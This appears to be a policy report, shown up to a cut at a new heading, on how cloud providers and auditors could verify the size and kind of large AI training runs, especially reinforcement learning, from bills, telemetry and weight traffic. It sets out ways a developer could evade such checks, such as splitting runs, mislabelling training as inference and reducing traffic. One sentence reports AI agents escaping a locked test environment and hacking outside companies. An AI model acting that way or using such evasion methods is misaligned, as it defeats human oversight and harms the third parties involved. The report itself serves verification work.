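# Verifying large AI training runs through cloud compute reporting and auditing

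## How training runs use rented chips and what a verifier wants to know

Companies that develop large AI models (developers) often train them on chips rented from a cloud company (the provider). The provider records how many chips of each type it rented to each account, and for how many hours. With cloud compute reporting, a verifier such as a government, a treaty body or a rival company could use these records to check a developer's claims about its training. The provider would report large jobs or confirm the developer's own reports. An auditor, a third party with access to the records, could then examine them on the verifier's behalf. Parts of this idea have become law, but much of it is still only a proposal.

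### Training, inference and reinforcement learning

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a program that uses them to predict how a text continues. Training is computation that changes the weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts text from a huge collection one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each batch, the training software adjusts the weights to make the correct predictions more likely. For the largest models, pretraining takes weeks or months on thousands of chips, which need fast links between them because they must keep exchanging results.

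Inference means running a model with fixed weights to produce output, as a chatbot does whenever it answers a customer. The total computation can be enormous, but each request is small and separate, so a company can spread the work over many sites.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts at tasks, such as programming problems. Each attempt is called a rollout. A test, a person or another model scores the attempts, and the software changes the model's weights to favour the better ones. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, describes RL as the second stage of training, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. The model has to generate attempts before they can be scored, so an RL run spends much of its time generating output, as an ordinary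 chatbot service does.

### Who holds the chips

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, describes the simplest arrangement, in which developers rent from Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, in data centres with tens of thousands of AI chips. Providers bill by the chip-hour, meaning one chip reserved or used for one hour, and collect data to monitor performance. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Invoices on this scale have some value as evidence, because the customer has a reason to dispute an overcharge and the provider has a reason not to undercharge.

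Other developers use their parent company's cloud, as Google DeepMind uses Google's. The usage records may be just as detailed, but the company under scrutiny keeps them. Erben and colleagues accept that provider data is less useful to a regulator in such cases.

A developer can also own its data centre. The research group Epoch AI lists SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest AI data centre in the world, and SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI. When a developer trains on its own chips, there is no outside provider, so a verifier has to rely on the developer's own logs or on physical signs such as power use.

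### Two ways to count a run

The size of a run is the number of operations it takes. An operation, or FLOP, is one floating-point calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. Erben and colleagues describe two ways to estimate the total.

The first works from the model. To process one token, a model performs about two operations for each of its parameters. Training also requires a backward pass, in which the software works out how to change each weight, and this costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

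training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

inference operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

For models that use only some of their weights on each token, the formula counts only the active parameters. It also leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text. The error is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count.

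The second way works from the hardware:

operations = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet. For Nvidia's H100 chip, it is close to 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers and about double that with 8-bit numbers. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the job achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. Erben and colleagues give a range of 20% to 60% for training language models.

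A training run of 10^26 operations might use chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, at 40% utilisation. Each chip would deliver 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so the run would need 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. On 50,000 chips, it would take about 58 days.

A verifier would have to do this calculation in reverse, estimating operations from chip-hours, and the result would be less exact. Suppose a provider's records show 69 million chip-hours on these chips but not the utilisation. The customer performed 5 × 10^25 operations if utilisation was 20%, and 1.5 × 10^26 if it was 60%. Both figures could double if the customer used 8-bit numbers. Chip-hours also do not distinguish training from inference. With 10^26 operations, a developer could train a model with 100 billion active parameters on about 170 trillion tokens or have the finished model process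 500 trillion, and the bill would be the same at equal utilisation.

Erben and colleagues nevertheless prefer the hardware method for regulation, because it covers every training technique, including RL, and does not require developers to reveal the model's design or the dataset's size. Its weakness is that it gives only a total for the hardware, with no breakdown of what the operations were for.

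### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is a number of operations above which a legal duty applies, such as a duty to notify a regulator. Most thresholds now under debate are 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Lawmakers use the number of operations as a stand-in for what a model can do. Erben and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that more computation has tended to produce more capable models, that developers can estimate the figure before training starts, and that outsiders can check it without seeing the model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that large clusters of chips are hard to hide and that one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

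The main objection to a compute threshold is that better algorithms keep reducing the number of operations needed for a given ability. Erben and colleagues answer that a threshold should only pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, and that regulators should revise it as the field advances. Recent evidence strengthens the objection. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss strong models, and that Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June.

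A lower threshold gives a verifier more customers to check. At 10^25 operations, the run in the example above needs 5,000 chips instead of 50,000 for 58 days, and many more customers rent on that scale.

### Why the matter is live in late 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement had more than 1,200 signatories by the next day, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories explain that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone (full text reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). OpenAI and Anthropic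 both endorsed the statement. A week before it was published, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

A company that agrees to slow down will want to verify that its rivals have slowed down too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, calls for laws that would require audits, place outside evaluators inside AI companies and limit the pace of development, but he rejects a complete pause.

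Some proposals would regulate the use of chips directly. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that companies might have to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers. Auditors would then need to confirm that compute reported as customer inference was really used for that. The group sees an obvious loophole, since a developer could have another company generate RL rollouts, book the work as customer service, and train on the results. It would therefore forbid developers to buy AI-generated data from outside or to train on customers' data. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that each company regularly disclose how it divides its compute and that an independent auditor check the disclosures.

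Training runs can be measured in ways other than compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. As Kaplan notes, pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage, so a limit on loss alone would not cover RL. Chip-hours are a cruder measure, but they include RL.

### The four questions

A verifier needs to know what kind of job was run, how large it was, who ran it, and whether the records are complete and true. A method that works well for one of these questions may be no help with another.

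The kind of job matters because most rules on training don't cover inference, scientific computing, or other work that uses the same chips. As a simple indicator, Erben and colleagues propose that a customer who held tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for long enough probably conducted a large training run. This is evidence of what the customer could have done, and it is weaker where large clusters also serve chatbots. Some rules would need finer distinctions. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early design for monitoring AI chips, gives the example of a rule that depends on how much reinforcement learning a model received for writing code.

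Rental records give an upper limit on the size of a training run. The provider can estimate total operations by multiplying chips, hours, peak speed and an assumed utilisation, but the total covers everything the customer did with the chips. The 69 million chip-hours in the example could be one run of 10^26 operations or ten unrelated runs of 10^25, and only the single run would meet a threshold of 10^26.

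The name on a cloud account may belong to a subsidiary, a reseller or a shell company. Some proposals would therefore require providers to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is and who owns or controls it. Banks already run these checks to prevent money laundering.

A verifier also wants to know whether the records are complete and true, since a developer may have something to hide. Shavit assumes a developer that will break a rule only if it can still appear to comply. Such a developer might split a run among several providers, so that each holds accurate records of one harmless-looking part. It might also label training as inference or leave some chips out of the records. The UN Scientific Advisory Board holds that self-reporting does not replace outside verification.

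### Declared and undeclared runs

Checking a declared run is the easier task, because the verifier starts with a figure. It can ask the developer for both estimates, one from the model and one from the hardware, and compare them. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a breach, but honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. A developer that used 1.5 × 10^26 operations could declare 0.9 × 10^26, below a threshold of 10^26, and stay within that margin. A developer could also falsify both estimates consistently, so records from an independent provider help.

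If a run is undeclared, the verifier has no reported figure to test. The verifier must first find out who had enough chips, through KYC checks on large customers or a map of large data centres, and then establish what those chips were doing. Shavit proposes proving that no forbidden run took place partly by proving which runs did, so that the permitted work accounts for the chips' time. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme that combines the two tasks, in which developers would notify an authority before training a highly capable model and providers would confirm the notification before granting access to large amounts of compute. The provider's check would not cover a developer that trained on its own chips.

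The search also has to extend well beyond the leading AI developers. Epoch AI estimates that together they probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, even counting the labs within Google and Meta. Shavit adds that many older chips lack the security features needed for monitoring, and that these unmonitored chips limit how small a run anyone can reliably detect.

Anthropic's disclosed figure of under 10^26 operations is relevant to that limit. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reports that the figure includes RL and worries that clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Another user, Vladimir_Nesov, replied that the disclosure covers most of the year's Claude models and that the strongest ones could still have used more.

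## What a large reinforcement-learning run looks like from outside

The rental record for an RL run has the same entries as one for a pretraining run, but the chips do different work during the hours billed. In pretraining, all the chips work on one continuous job, whereas an RL run combines generating, scoring and learning. Several developers have published enough detail to show how these jobs fit together and how many chips each one takes.

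### One step of a run

An RL run repeats a cycle called a step. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the fullest public descriptions of such a run. It covers a model that the company Prime Intellect trained on 512 Nvidia H200 chips, starting from another developer's pretrained model and adding further training, including RL.

Each training step begins with a batch of tasks, and Prime Intellect used 256 at a time, from mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, web research and software repair. The model attempted each task 16 times, producing 4,096 rollouts of up to about 65,000 tokens each. The servers that generated the rollouts ran vLLM, an open-source program that many companies also use to serve chatbots, and accepted requests in the same format as OpenAI's commercial service. The main addition was a command for loading new weights. A cloud provider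 that could list the software on these machines would find little to distinguish them from servers running a chatbot for customers.

Many tasks involve tools. For example, the developer usually has to run a program to score it. Prime Intellect ran the model's code in sandboxes (isolated environments on ordinary processors) and kept more than 4,000 open at once. In software-repair tasks, the model could spend up to 200 turns typing commands and reading the results before the final tests. In web research, it sent queries to an outside search service. Pretraining involves none of this activity, but a coding agent working for a customer does much the same.

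The next step is scoring. A simple program can check a definite answer, but a model used as a judge needs its own AI chips. *Thomson* (2026) describes a model for legal and other professional work whose developers reserved 32 Nvidia B200 chips for judging throughout the RL stages. The rest of the RL work used another 208 chips, and later 224.

The training software then compares each score with the average for the same task. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and 4 of 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. The software changes the weights to make the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. Prime Intellect discarded such groups. So did the Chinese company Xiaomi, according to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), its report on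 a model with about a trillion parameters. The chips in these runs therefore generate more rollouts than the training software uses.

At the end of the step, the software sends the new weights to the generating servers, which use them for further attempts.

### Synchronous and asynchronous runs

In a synchronous run, each part of the cycle waits for the part before it. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on an earlier Prime Intellect model, gives two widely used RL programs, verl and TRL, as examples of software that alternates between generating and training in a single process. The same chips can do both jobs in turn, so their activity alternates between two patterns. Rollouts vary greatly in length, so after the short ones finish, much of the hardware sits idle until the longest is done.

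In an asynchronous run, the generating servers keep working with slightly old weights while the training software prepares new ones. Prime Intellect's servers started a new group of rollouts whenever one finished, which kept the number in progress constant. When new weights were ready, the servers paused, loaded them and continued the same unfinished rollouts. Several versions of the model could therefore contribute to one rollout, and the company discarded any rollout written by more than eight versions. A step took about 25 minutes with these mid-rollout updates and more than twice as long without them.

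*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) compared two asynchronous designs. In one, the generating chips completed a large batch, and the training chips then made several updates from it. In the other, the generating chips ran continuously and received new weights after every update. Final performance was similar, but the continuous design reached it with less compute because the chips spent less time idle. Developers therefore have a financial reason to choose the continuous design, which also smooths out the alternating pattern that an observer might look for.

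Asynchronous runs often use separate chips for generating and learning. Prime Intellect used 60 machines with eight chips each for RL, 44 for generating and 16 for learning. Each generating machine worked as an independent server, and output rose in proportion to the number of these machines. Only the learning machines had to constantly exchange results with one another.

This weakens the simple indicator that Erben and colleagues proposed, a customer holding tens of thousands of chips on a fast network. In an RL run, only the learning chips may fit that description. The generating chips could be on a slower network or, as in *INTELLECT-2*, spread across other sites.

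### How the chip-hours divide

By the earlier formulas, a model with N active parameters takes about 2N operations to generate a token and 6N to train on it. If chip-hours were proportional to operations, generation would account for a quarter of the total.

Generation takes longer than that because it usually achieves lower utilisation. A model writes one token at a time, and for each one the chip must read weights from memory while doing relatively little arithmetic. In learning, the rollout already exists, so the chip can process all its tokens together. As an illustration, assume 10% utilisation for generating and 40% for learning, on chips with a peak speed of P:

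generating: 2N ÷ 0.10P = 20N/P seconds per token

learning: 6N ÷ 0.40P = 15N/P seconds per token

If the software learns from every rollout, generation takes 20 of every 35 chip-hours, or 57%. If it learns from only one rollout in four, the chips generate four tokens for every token learned from, and generation takes 80 of every 95 chip-hours, or 84%.

The table applies this to the earlier example of 50,000 chips for 58 days, at a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second.

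| Use of the chips | Average utilisation | Chips generating | Total operations | Operations spent on learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 40% | None | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| RL, learning from every rollout | 23% | 28,600 | 5.7 × 10^25 | 4.3 × 10^25 |
| RL, learning from one rollout in four | 15% | 42,100 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 |

The bill shows about 70 million chip-hours in all three cases. A verifier who saw only the bill and assumed 40% utilisation would overestimate the number of operations in the RL run by a factor of about two or three. An RL run that took 10^26 operations would need 120 to 190 million chip-hours, so it would be more conspicuous in rental records than a pretraining run with the same number of operations. The last column matters if a rule counts only the operations that change the weights, not the rollouts.

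The utilisation figures are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining and 5% to 20% for RL. For the same bill, the RL range gives between 1.3 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 operations. Even a verifier who knew that the whole bill was for RL would have a fourfold range of possible sizes for the run.

### Published runs

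Some developers have reported how many chips they used for RL and how they divided the work. Where a report doesn't give total chip-hours, the figure below is calculated from the chips and times it does give.

| Source | Chips used for RL | Chip-hours | Division of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1-Zero model | 512 H800 | About 101,000 | – |
| Khatri and colleagues, largest run | 80 GB200 | 100,000 | 80% of chips generating |
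| Senghaas and colleagues | 480 H200 | At most about 740,000, including other training and trials | 73% of chips generating |
| *Thomson*, large model | 240, then 256 B200 | About 50,500 | 13% of chip-hours on judging |
| *MiMo-V2.6*, Pro model | "Thousands" | Cost of $2.6 million | 44% of cost on generating, 43% on learning, 13% on grading |

The two runs with separate generating chips fall between the 57% and 84% of the worked example. Xiaomi's run has a lower share. Its report explains that large batches keep the generating chips' memory full, which makes better use of their computing capacity. A small helper model also drafts seven tokens at a time for the main model to check together. By the formula, generating and learning take equal time when generating reaches a third of learning's utilisation and no rollouts are wasted. The worked example assumed a quarter, so a fairly small efficiency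 gain is enough to explain the difference.

Grading models also run mostly as inference. Generation and grading together account for 56% of the cost of Xiaomi's run. An observer who could recognise inference but could not tell what it was for would put that 56% in the same category as chatbot use.

These runs are much smaller than the worked example. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 0.15% as many chip-hours for R1-Zero as in that example. At Epoch AI's range of utilisation, that is between 2 × 10^22 and 7 × 10^22 operations, far below any threshold under discussion. The published shares show that the arithmetic is reasonable for runs on hundreds or thousands of chips, but a developer with 50,000 chips may organise the work differently.

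Trials can also use more compute than the run they prepare for. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours in their whole study, four times as many as in the largest run. Many of the trials had the same arrangement of generating and learning chips, so their combined usage on one account could look like a single long run, although each produced a different model.

Breakdowns also add to the bill. *MiMo-V2.6* reports stoppages from memory errors, a failed connection to the grader, and rollouts that exceeded the chips' memory. A customer who has reserved chips normally pays for them during such stoppages, so the bill includes time when no training took place.

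### RL's share of frontier training

When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI. RL still used little compute in the first openly documented reasoning models. Khatri and colleagues put the RL compute for R1-Zero at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They also report that OpenAI increased its RL compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and that xAI made a similar jump from Grok-3 to Grok-4. A tenfold increase from a few percent could bring RL close to half of pretraining compute, but these comparisons do not include the starting share for either company.

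Xiaomi's figures allow a rough estimate of the RL compute for a more recent model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The model has 42 billion active parameters and was trained on 30 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about 7.6 × 10^24 operations. At 40% utilisation on chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, that is 5.2 million chip-hours. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on RL, which would buy 1.3 million chip-hours at $2 each, a quarter of the pretraining figure, or an eighth at $4 each. The RL stage raised the model's score on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, from 58.4 to 72.6, and in Xiaomi's final comparison the model came within about two points of Claude Opus 5. An RL stage well below 10^25 operations can therefore produce a large gain in ability, although it still adds to the model's total compute.

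RL accounts for 57% of Thomson's reported chip-hours and 44% of its operations. Both figures overstate RL's share of the compute behind the finished model because they leave out the pretraining of its base model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B. The operation count is less reliable than the chip-hours because it depends on utilisation, which the developers estimated from a smaller model. Their figure of 85% for one non-RL stage is well above the normal range of 20% to 60% that Erben and colleagues give.

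Small experiments suggest that the best share of compute for RL rises with the total compute budget. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that the best share rose from about 20% for models with 50 million parameters to 28% for models with 680 million. Performance changed little near the best share, so the exact percentages matter less than the upward trend. Xiaomi's model is about 1,500 times larger than the largest of these, so the trend can't be extended to it with confidence.

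The highest reported share comes from a coding model. The software company Cursor disclosed that it had used more compute for RL on its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model, according to *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) on Digital Applied's company blog. The blog concludes that the leading AI companies in general now spend more after pretraining than on pretraining. One product is weak support for that conclusion, especially when reported secondhand.

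Epoch AI describes the data on RL scaling as thin and thinks RL has probably become more efficient since o1 and o3, so the early growth rates are a poor guide to late 2026. Anthropic's figure of under 10^26 operations is a combined total for pretraining and RL. Even if each stage used half the operations, RL could account for most of the bill, because at 40% utilisation for pretraining and 15% for RL, it would use 73% of the chip-hours.

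Better figures may come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public be able to see how AI companies allocate compute. Such a disclosure would show how much compute goes to RL only if it separated rollouts from other inference. Larsen and Dean's plan groups rollouts with evaluations and the company's own coding agents in a single category, "internal inference".

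### Weight traffic

The repeated delivery of new weights is the clearest physical difference between an RL run and ordinary inference. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a terabyte in size. If the developer refreshes the weights every ten minutes, each generating site receives an average of 1.7 gigabytes a second. The servers within the site must then pass copies to one another or fetch their own.

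Ten minutes is a realistic interval between weight updates. Khatri and colleagues completed 7,400 steps in their largest run, which works out at about ten minutes a step on 80 chips. Prime Intellect's steps took 25 minutes, and its model has 106 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the weights come to 212 gigabytes, so sending them once per step requires an average of 0.14 gigabytes a second for each copy of the model that receives them.

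Inside a data centre, this traffic is easy to miss. Prime Intellect's machines had network connections of 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second, so a continuous flow of 0.14 gigabytes a second would use about 0.3% of one connection. Between data centres, the terabyte example would need a steady 13 gigabits a second, which should be easier to notice.

A service that runs a model for customers needs new weights when the developer releases a new model. It also loads the existing weights when it adds or replaces a server, so large transfers do not prove that an RL run is under way. In an RL run, the timing of the transfers follows the training steps, and each transfer carries different weights. A provider that sees only the volume of encrypted traffic could check the timing but could not tell whether the weights had changed.

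Developers can reduce the traffic in several ways:

- **Smaller numbers.** Xiaomi prepared its model to work with four-bit weights. Sending weights in that format would take about half a byte per parameter and cut the flow in the terabyte example to about 0.8 gigabytes a second.
- **Fewer updates.** Khatri and colleagues got the best results when the learning chips could run up to eight steps ahead of the generating chips. That tolerance suggests a developer could skip some deliveries. Sending every eighth version in four-bit form would bring the flow down to 0.1 gigabytes a second.
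- **Partial updates.** A developer could send only the weights that have changed, or train a small add-on to the model and leave the other weights fixed.

Heavy, regular weight traffic would give a verifier good reason to suspect RL, but light traffic would be poor evidence against it, because even honest developers have commercial reasons to reduce this traffic.

Traffic in the opposite direction can also be substantial, mainly because the model uses only some of its internal blocks, called experts, for each token, and the training software needs a record of which ones. Xiaomi's run used 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens per step, and MiMo-V2.6-Pro makes about 550 expert choices per token. At two bytes per choice, the record for one step would be three to four terabytes, which is more than the weights. The text of the rollouts would add only 11 to 15 gigabytes at four bytes a token. Compression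 could shrink the record, and other designs may not need it, but a service running a model for customers would have little reason to send such records anywhere.

### Which traces set RL apart

RL is easiest to confuse with a company's internal use of agents. Both run the company's own models without requests from outside customers, and both may involve hours of software tasks in sandboxes. Prime Intellect ran evaluations on the same servers as its rollouts, mixing the two kinds of request. An attempt becomes a rollout when it is used in training, and a company could save its coding agents' work and train on it weeks later. An observer would then see no weight updates while the agents were running.

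The table compares an RL run with each alternative, assuming the developer does not try to disguise the workload. A provider might see most of these traces in its own readings, but it generally needs the developer's logs or the text to recognise repeated attempts at the same task.

| Trace of an RL run | Differs from pretraining? | Differs from customer inference? | Differs from internal agents? |
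|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips and hours | No | No | No |
| Large group of chips that constantly exchange results | No, though the group may be smaller | Usually; some large models also need several linked machines for inference | Usually, for the same reason |
| Many servers running inference software | Yes | No | No |
| No requests from outside users | No | Yes | No |
| Steady load through day and night | No | Partly; bulk jobs for customers can also be steady | Partly; agents can work overnight |
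| Thousands of sandboxes running code and tests | Yes | Partly; customers' coding agents also use them | No |
| New weights reaching the generating chips every few minutes | Yes | Yes, but the developer can make the traffic small or infrequent | Yes, with the same weakness |
| Records of generated text going to the learning chips | Yes | Partly; a developer may train on customers' conversations | Partly; a developer may train on its agents' work |
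| Many scored attempts at the same task | Yes | Usually | Partly; evaluations also repeat and score tasks |

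## What cloud providers can see

An RL run leaves traces in network traffic, chip activity and software. A verifier can use these traces only if someone records them, and when a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider is best placed to do so. Much of the thinking about this role for providers goes back to *Governing Through the Cloud* by Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), which built on an earlier proposal for identity checks on cloud customers. It argues that providers already have enough non-confidential data to tell what kind of job a customer ran and how much computation it used.

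### Four roles for the provider

Heim and colleagues compare cloud providers to banks, which have to identify their customers, keep records and stop suspicious payments. They propose four roles for cloud providers and judge how feasible each was in 2024.

| Role | What the provider would do | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securing | Protect models and data from theft and attack | Feasible against opportunists, but not against expert, well-funded attackers |
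| Record keeping | Keep organised records of each customer's usage | Highly feasible, since providers already do this |
| Verifying | Check who the customer is, what kind of job is running and how large it is | Likely feasible for identity, large pretraining runs and large-scale inference, but not for details such as the training data |
| Enforcing | Refuse or withdraw access to chips | Highly feasible for a whole account, but not for one particular model |

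The provider could keep the records itself instead of passing everything to the government, and release them in response to a legal demand or when it suspected a breach. As in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's scheme, it could also withhold chips for a very large run until the developer showed that it had notified the government.

The paper's conclusion about verification covers pretraining and inference but not RL. It places RL in a later "enhancement" stage, which it predicts will be smaller. It describes a typical large training run as tens of thousands of chips under a fairly constant load, with little internet traffic. An RL run that spreads the chips generating its samples over several sites would not fit this description.

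Since 2024, researchers have begun to test the verifying role. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, identified the type of job running on a single H200 chip with 97% accuracy from the chip's power draw. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tests a classifier that uses readings available to software. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would tap a cluster's network and record the traffic for later checks, but the design is still schematic.

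*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the billing records and related data cloud providers already keep cover the core indicators a regulator needs. The main gap is that nobody's records cover chips outside the cloud or show one customer's total use across several providers.

### What a bill can prove

A provider knows which chips a customer ordered, how the network connects them and how long the customer held them. It needs this information to set up the machines and bill the customer. Heim and colleagues rate this information as very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter. Names, addresses and payment details are easier to fake.

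Chips and hours are enough to calculate a ceiling on the customer's operations. The calculation is the same as the hardware method described earlier, but with utilisation set to 100%. For the rental of 50,000 chips for 58 days, or about 5 million seconds:

50,000 chips × 10^15 operations a second × 5 million seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10^26 operations

The customer could not have exceeded this total using 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, the maximum would be 5 × 10^26. The 16-bit maximum is 2.5 to 7 times what the pretraining and RL runs in the earlier examples used, and the bill would be the same if the chips had sat idle.

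A ceiling is more useful for ruling out large training runs than for detecting them. Even at full speed with 8-bit numbers, these chips would need about 14 million chip-hours to perform 10^26 operations. A verifier could rule out any customer that used fewer chip-hours, provided the customer had no other chips. A larger total would only justify further questions. For a threshold of 10^25, the cut-off would be 1.4 million chip-hours, or about 1,000 chips running for 58 days.

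### Network and power readings

Providers also monitor the whole cluster, mainly to find faults and keep performance high. In interviews with six providers in 2023 and 2024, Heim and colleagues learned that companies often used the resulting data to understand their customers' jobs and improve their service.

Traffic between machines can help show whether a customer ran one large job or several small ones, which can't be determined from a bill. Suppose the 50,000 chips form ten groups of 5,000, with heavy traffic inside each group and none between groups. For pretraining, this would be good evidence of ten separate runs of about 10^25 operations each, not one run of 10^26. The evidence is weaker for RL, because the servers that generate outputs need so little traffic. A provider would have to look for small, regular transfers before concluding that two groups were unrelated.

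Providers meter data entering and leaving the cluster, and some charge for it. They could use these measurements to detect that chips elsewhere were taking part in a run. In the earlier terabyte example, the weights sent to each generating site would total about 8.4 petabytes over 58 days, or about half a petabyte if the developer sent only every eighth version in four-bit form.

Power readings show roughly how hard the chips are working. Power use does not rise in proportion to the number of operations, so the provider would have to calibrate the readings for each type of chip. The EU already requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use and their incoming and outgoing data traffic. Each report covers a whole site, which may have many customers.

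### Readings from the chips

Readings from inside the machines are more informative. They show how busy a chip's arithmetic units are and how quickly it moves data to and from memory. CoreWeave, one of the largest companies specialising in AI chip rental, installs Nvidia's monitoring tool on every server in its managed service and runs the platform that stores the results. It offers the readings to customers to help them find faults and use the chips more efficiently.

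Crusoe's *CMK Telemetry* describes a similar service that already does a version of the calculation a verifier would need. It measures the share of time the chips' main arithmetic units are active and multiplies this by the chips' peak speed. If the result averaged 400 trillion operations a second per chip across the 50,000-chip rental, the customer would have performed about 10^26 operations. At 150 trillion, the total would be 3.8 × 10^25. With this measurement, the provider no longer has to guess utilisation, the largest source of error in the earlier estimates.

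The service assumes 16-bit numbers, so it could report as little as half the true number of operations for a job that used 8-bit numbers. Heim and colleagues point out that chips can count operations separately for each number format, but that providers rarely collect such detailed readings for individual customers. The reported total is also only an upper limit on the operations used in any single training run.

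Crusoe averages its readings over groups of machines that the customer defines. If a developer put chips used for generation and chips used for learning in separate groups, the provider might see one group running at perhaps 10% of peak speed and the other at 40%. That would be a useful hint of RL, although a customer running a chatbot and a training run in separate groups could produce the same pattern.

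How often a provider takes readings limits what it can learn. Crusoe takes one every 60 seconds, which gives 25 readings in one of Prime Intellect's 25-minute training steps. That should be enough to reveal the slow alternation between generating and learning in a synchronous run. One reading a minute is far too slow for the method that Gargiulo and Kulp tested, which uses power fluctuations at frequencies up to about 20,000 cycles a second.

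The readings are also available only for a short time. Crusoe lets customers see them for 30 days and system logs for seven, so by the end of a 58-day run the readings from the first four weeks would no longer be available. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, keeps a record of when a customer creates or deletes machines, which customers cannot edit. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* states that this record covers 90 days, and its *How CloudTrail works* states that customers must set up their own archive to keep a longer one. These limits apply to customers' access, and providers may keep internal copies for longer. Bills are likely to be kept longer than the other records because companies need them for their accounts.

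A law could require providers to keep the readings longer, or an auditor could collect them as they appear. CoreWeave already lets customers forward readings to systems outside its cloud. An auditor could receive these readings but would need some assurance that nobody had filtered or altered them on the way.

### Code, data and memory

A verifier could answer most of its questions from the customer's code and data, which would show whether the software was changing a model's weights, which tasks it was training the model on and how it scored the model's attempts. Providers do not normally inspect this material, and they design their services to keep it private.

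Heim and colleagues mention that providers could detect training without reading the customer's code, because training writes new weights to the chip's memory, whereas inference only reads them. No provider could detect these writes in 2024. A tool that did so would identify the chips that update the model in an RL run, and it might also identify the chips that generate outputs, because they receive new weights every few minutes.

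Cloud companies do inspect memory for other purposes. Google Cloud scans customers' virtual machines for hidden cryptocurrency mining, which criminals often run on hijacked accounts. The scan works from the hypervisor, the layer of software that creates the virtual machines, so it needs no program inside them. A provider can therefore already recognise one kind of job by inspecting memory. Customers want this scan, however, and can switch it off, which a developer hiding a training run would have good reason to do.

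Some customers can also use confidential computing, in which the processor keeps code and data in a protected area that the machine's operator cannot read. Nvidia has offered this feature since the H100. At launch, Google's mining scan did not process memory from machines marked "Confidential", according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

The same technology could help a verifier, because the processor can produce a signed statement about the software it is running. Heim and colleagues hope developers will use such statements to prove, for example, that they ran a safety test or left a certain dataset out of training, without revealing anything else. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated these methods in commercial use, and researchers had done less work on proving how much compute a run used. The methods also need the developer's cooperation, so they suit declared runs better than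 undeclared ones.

### How the type of rental limits the view

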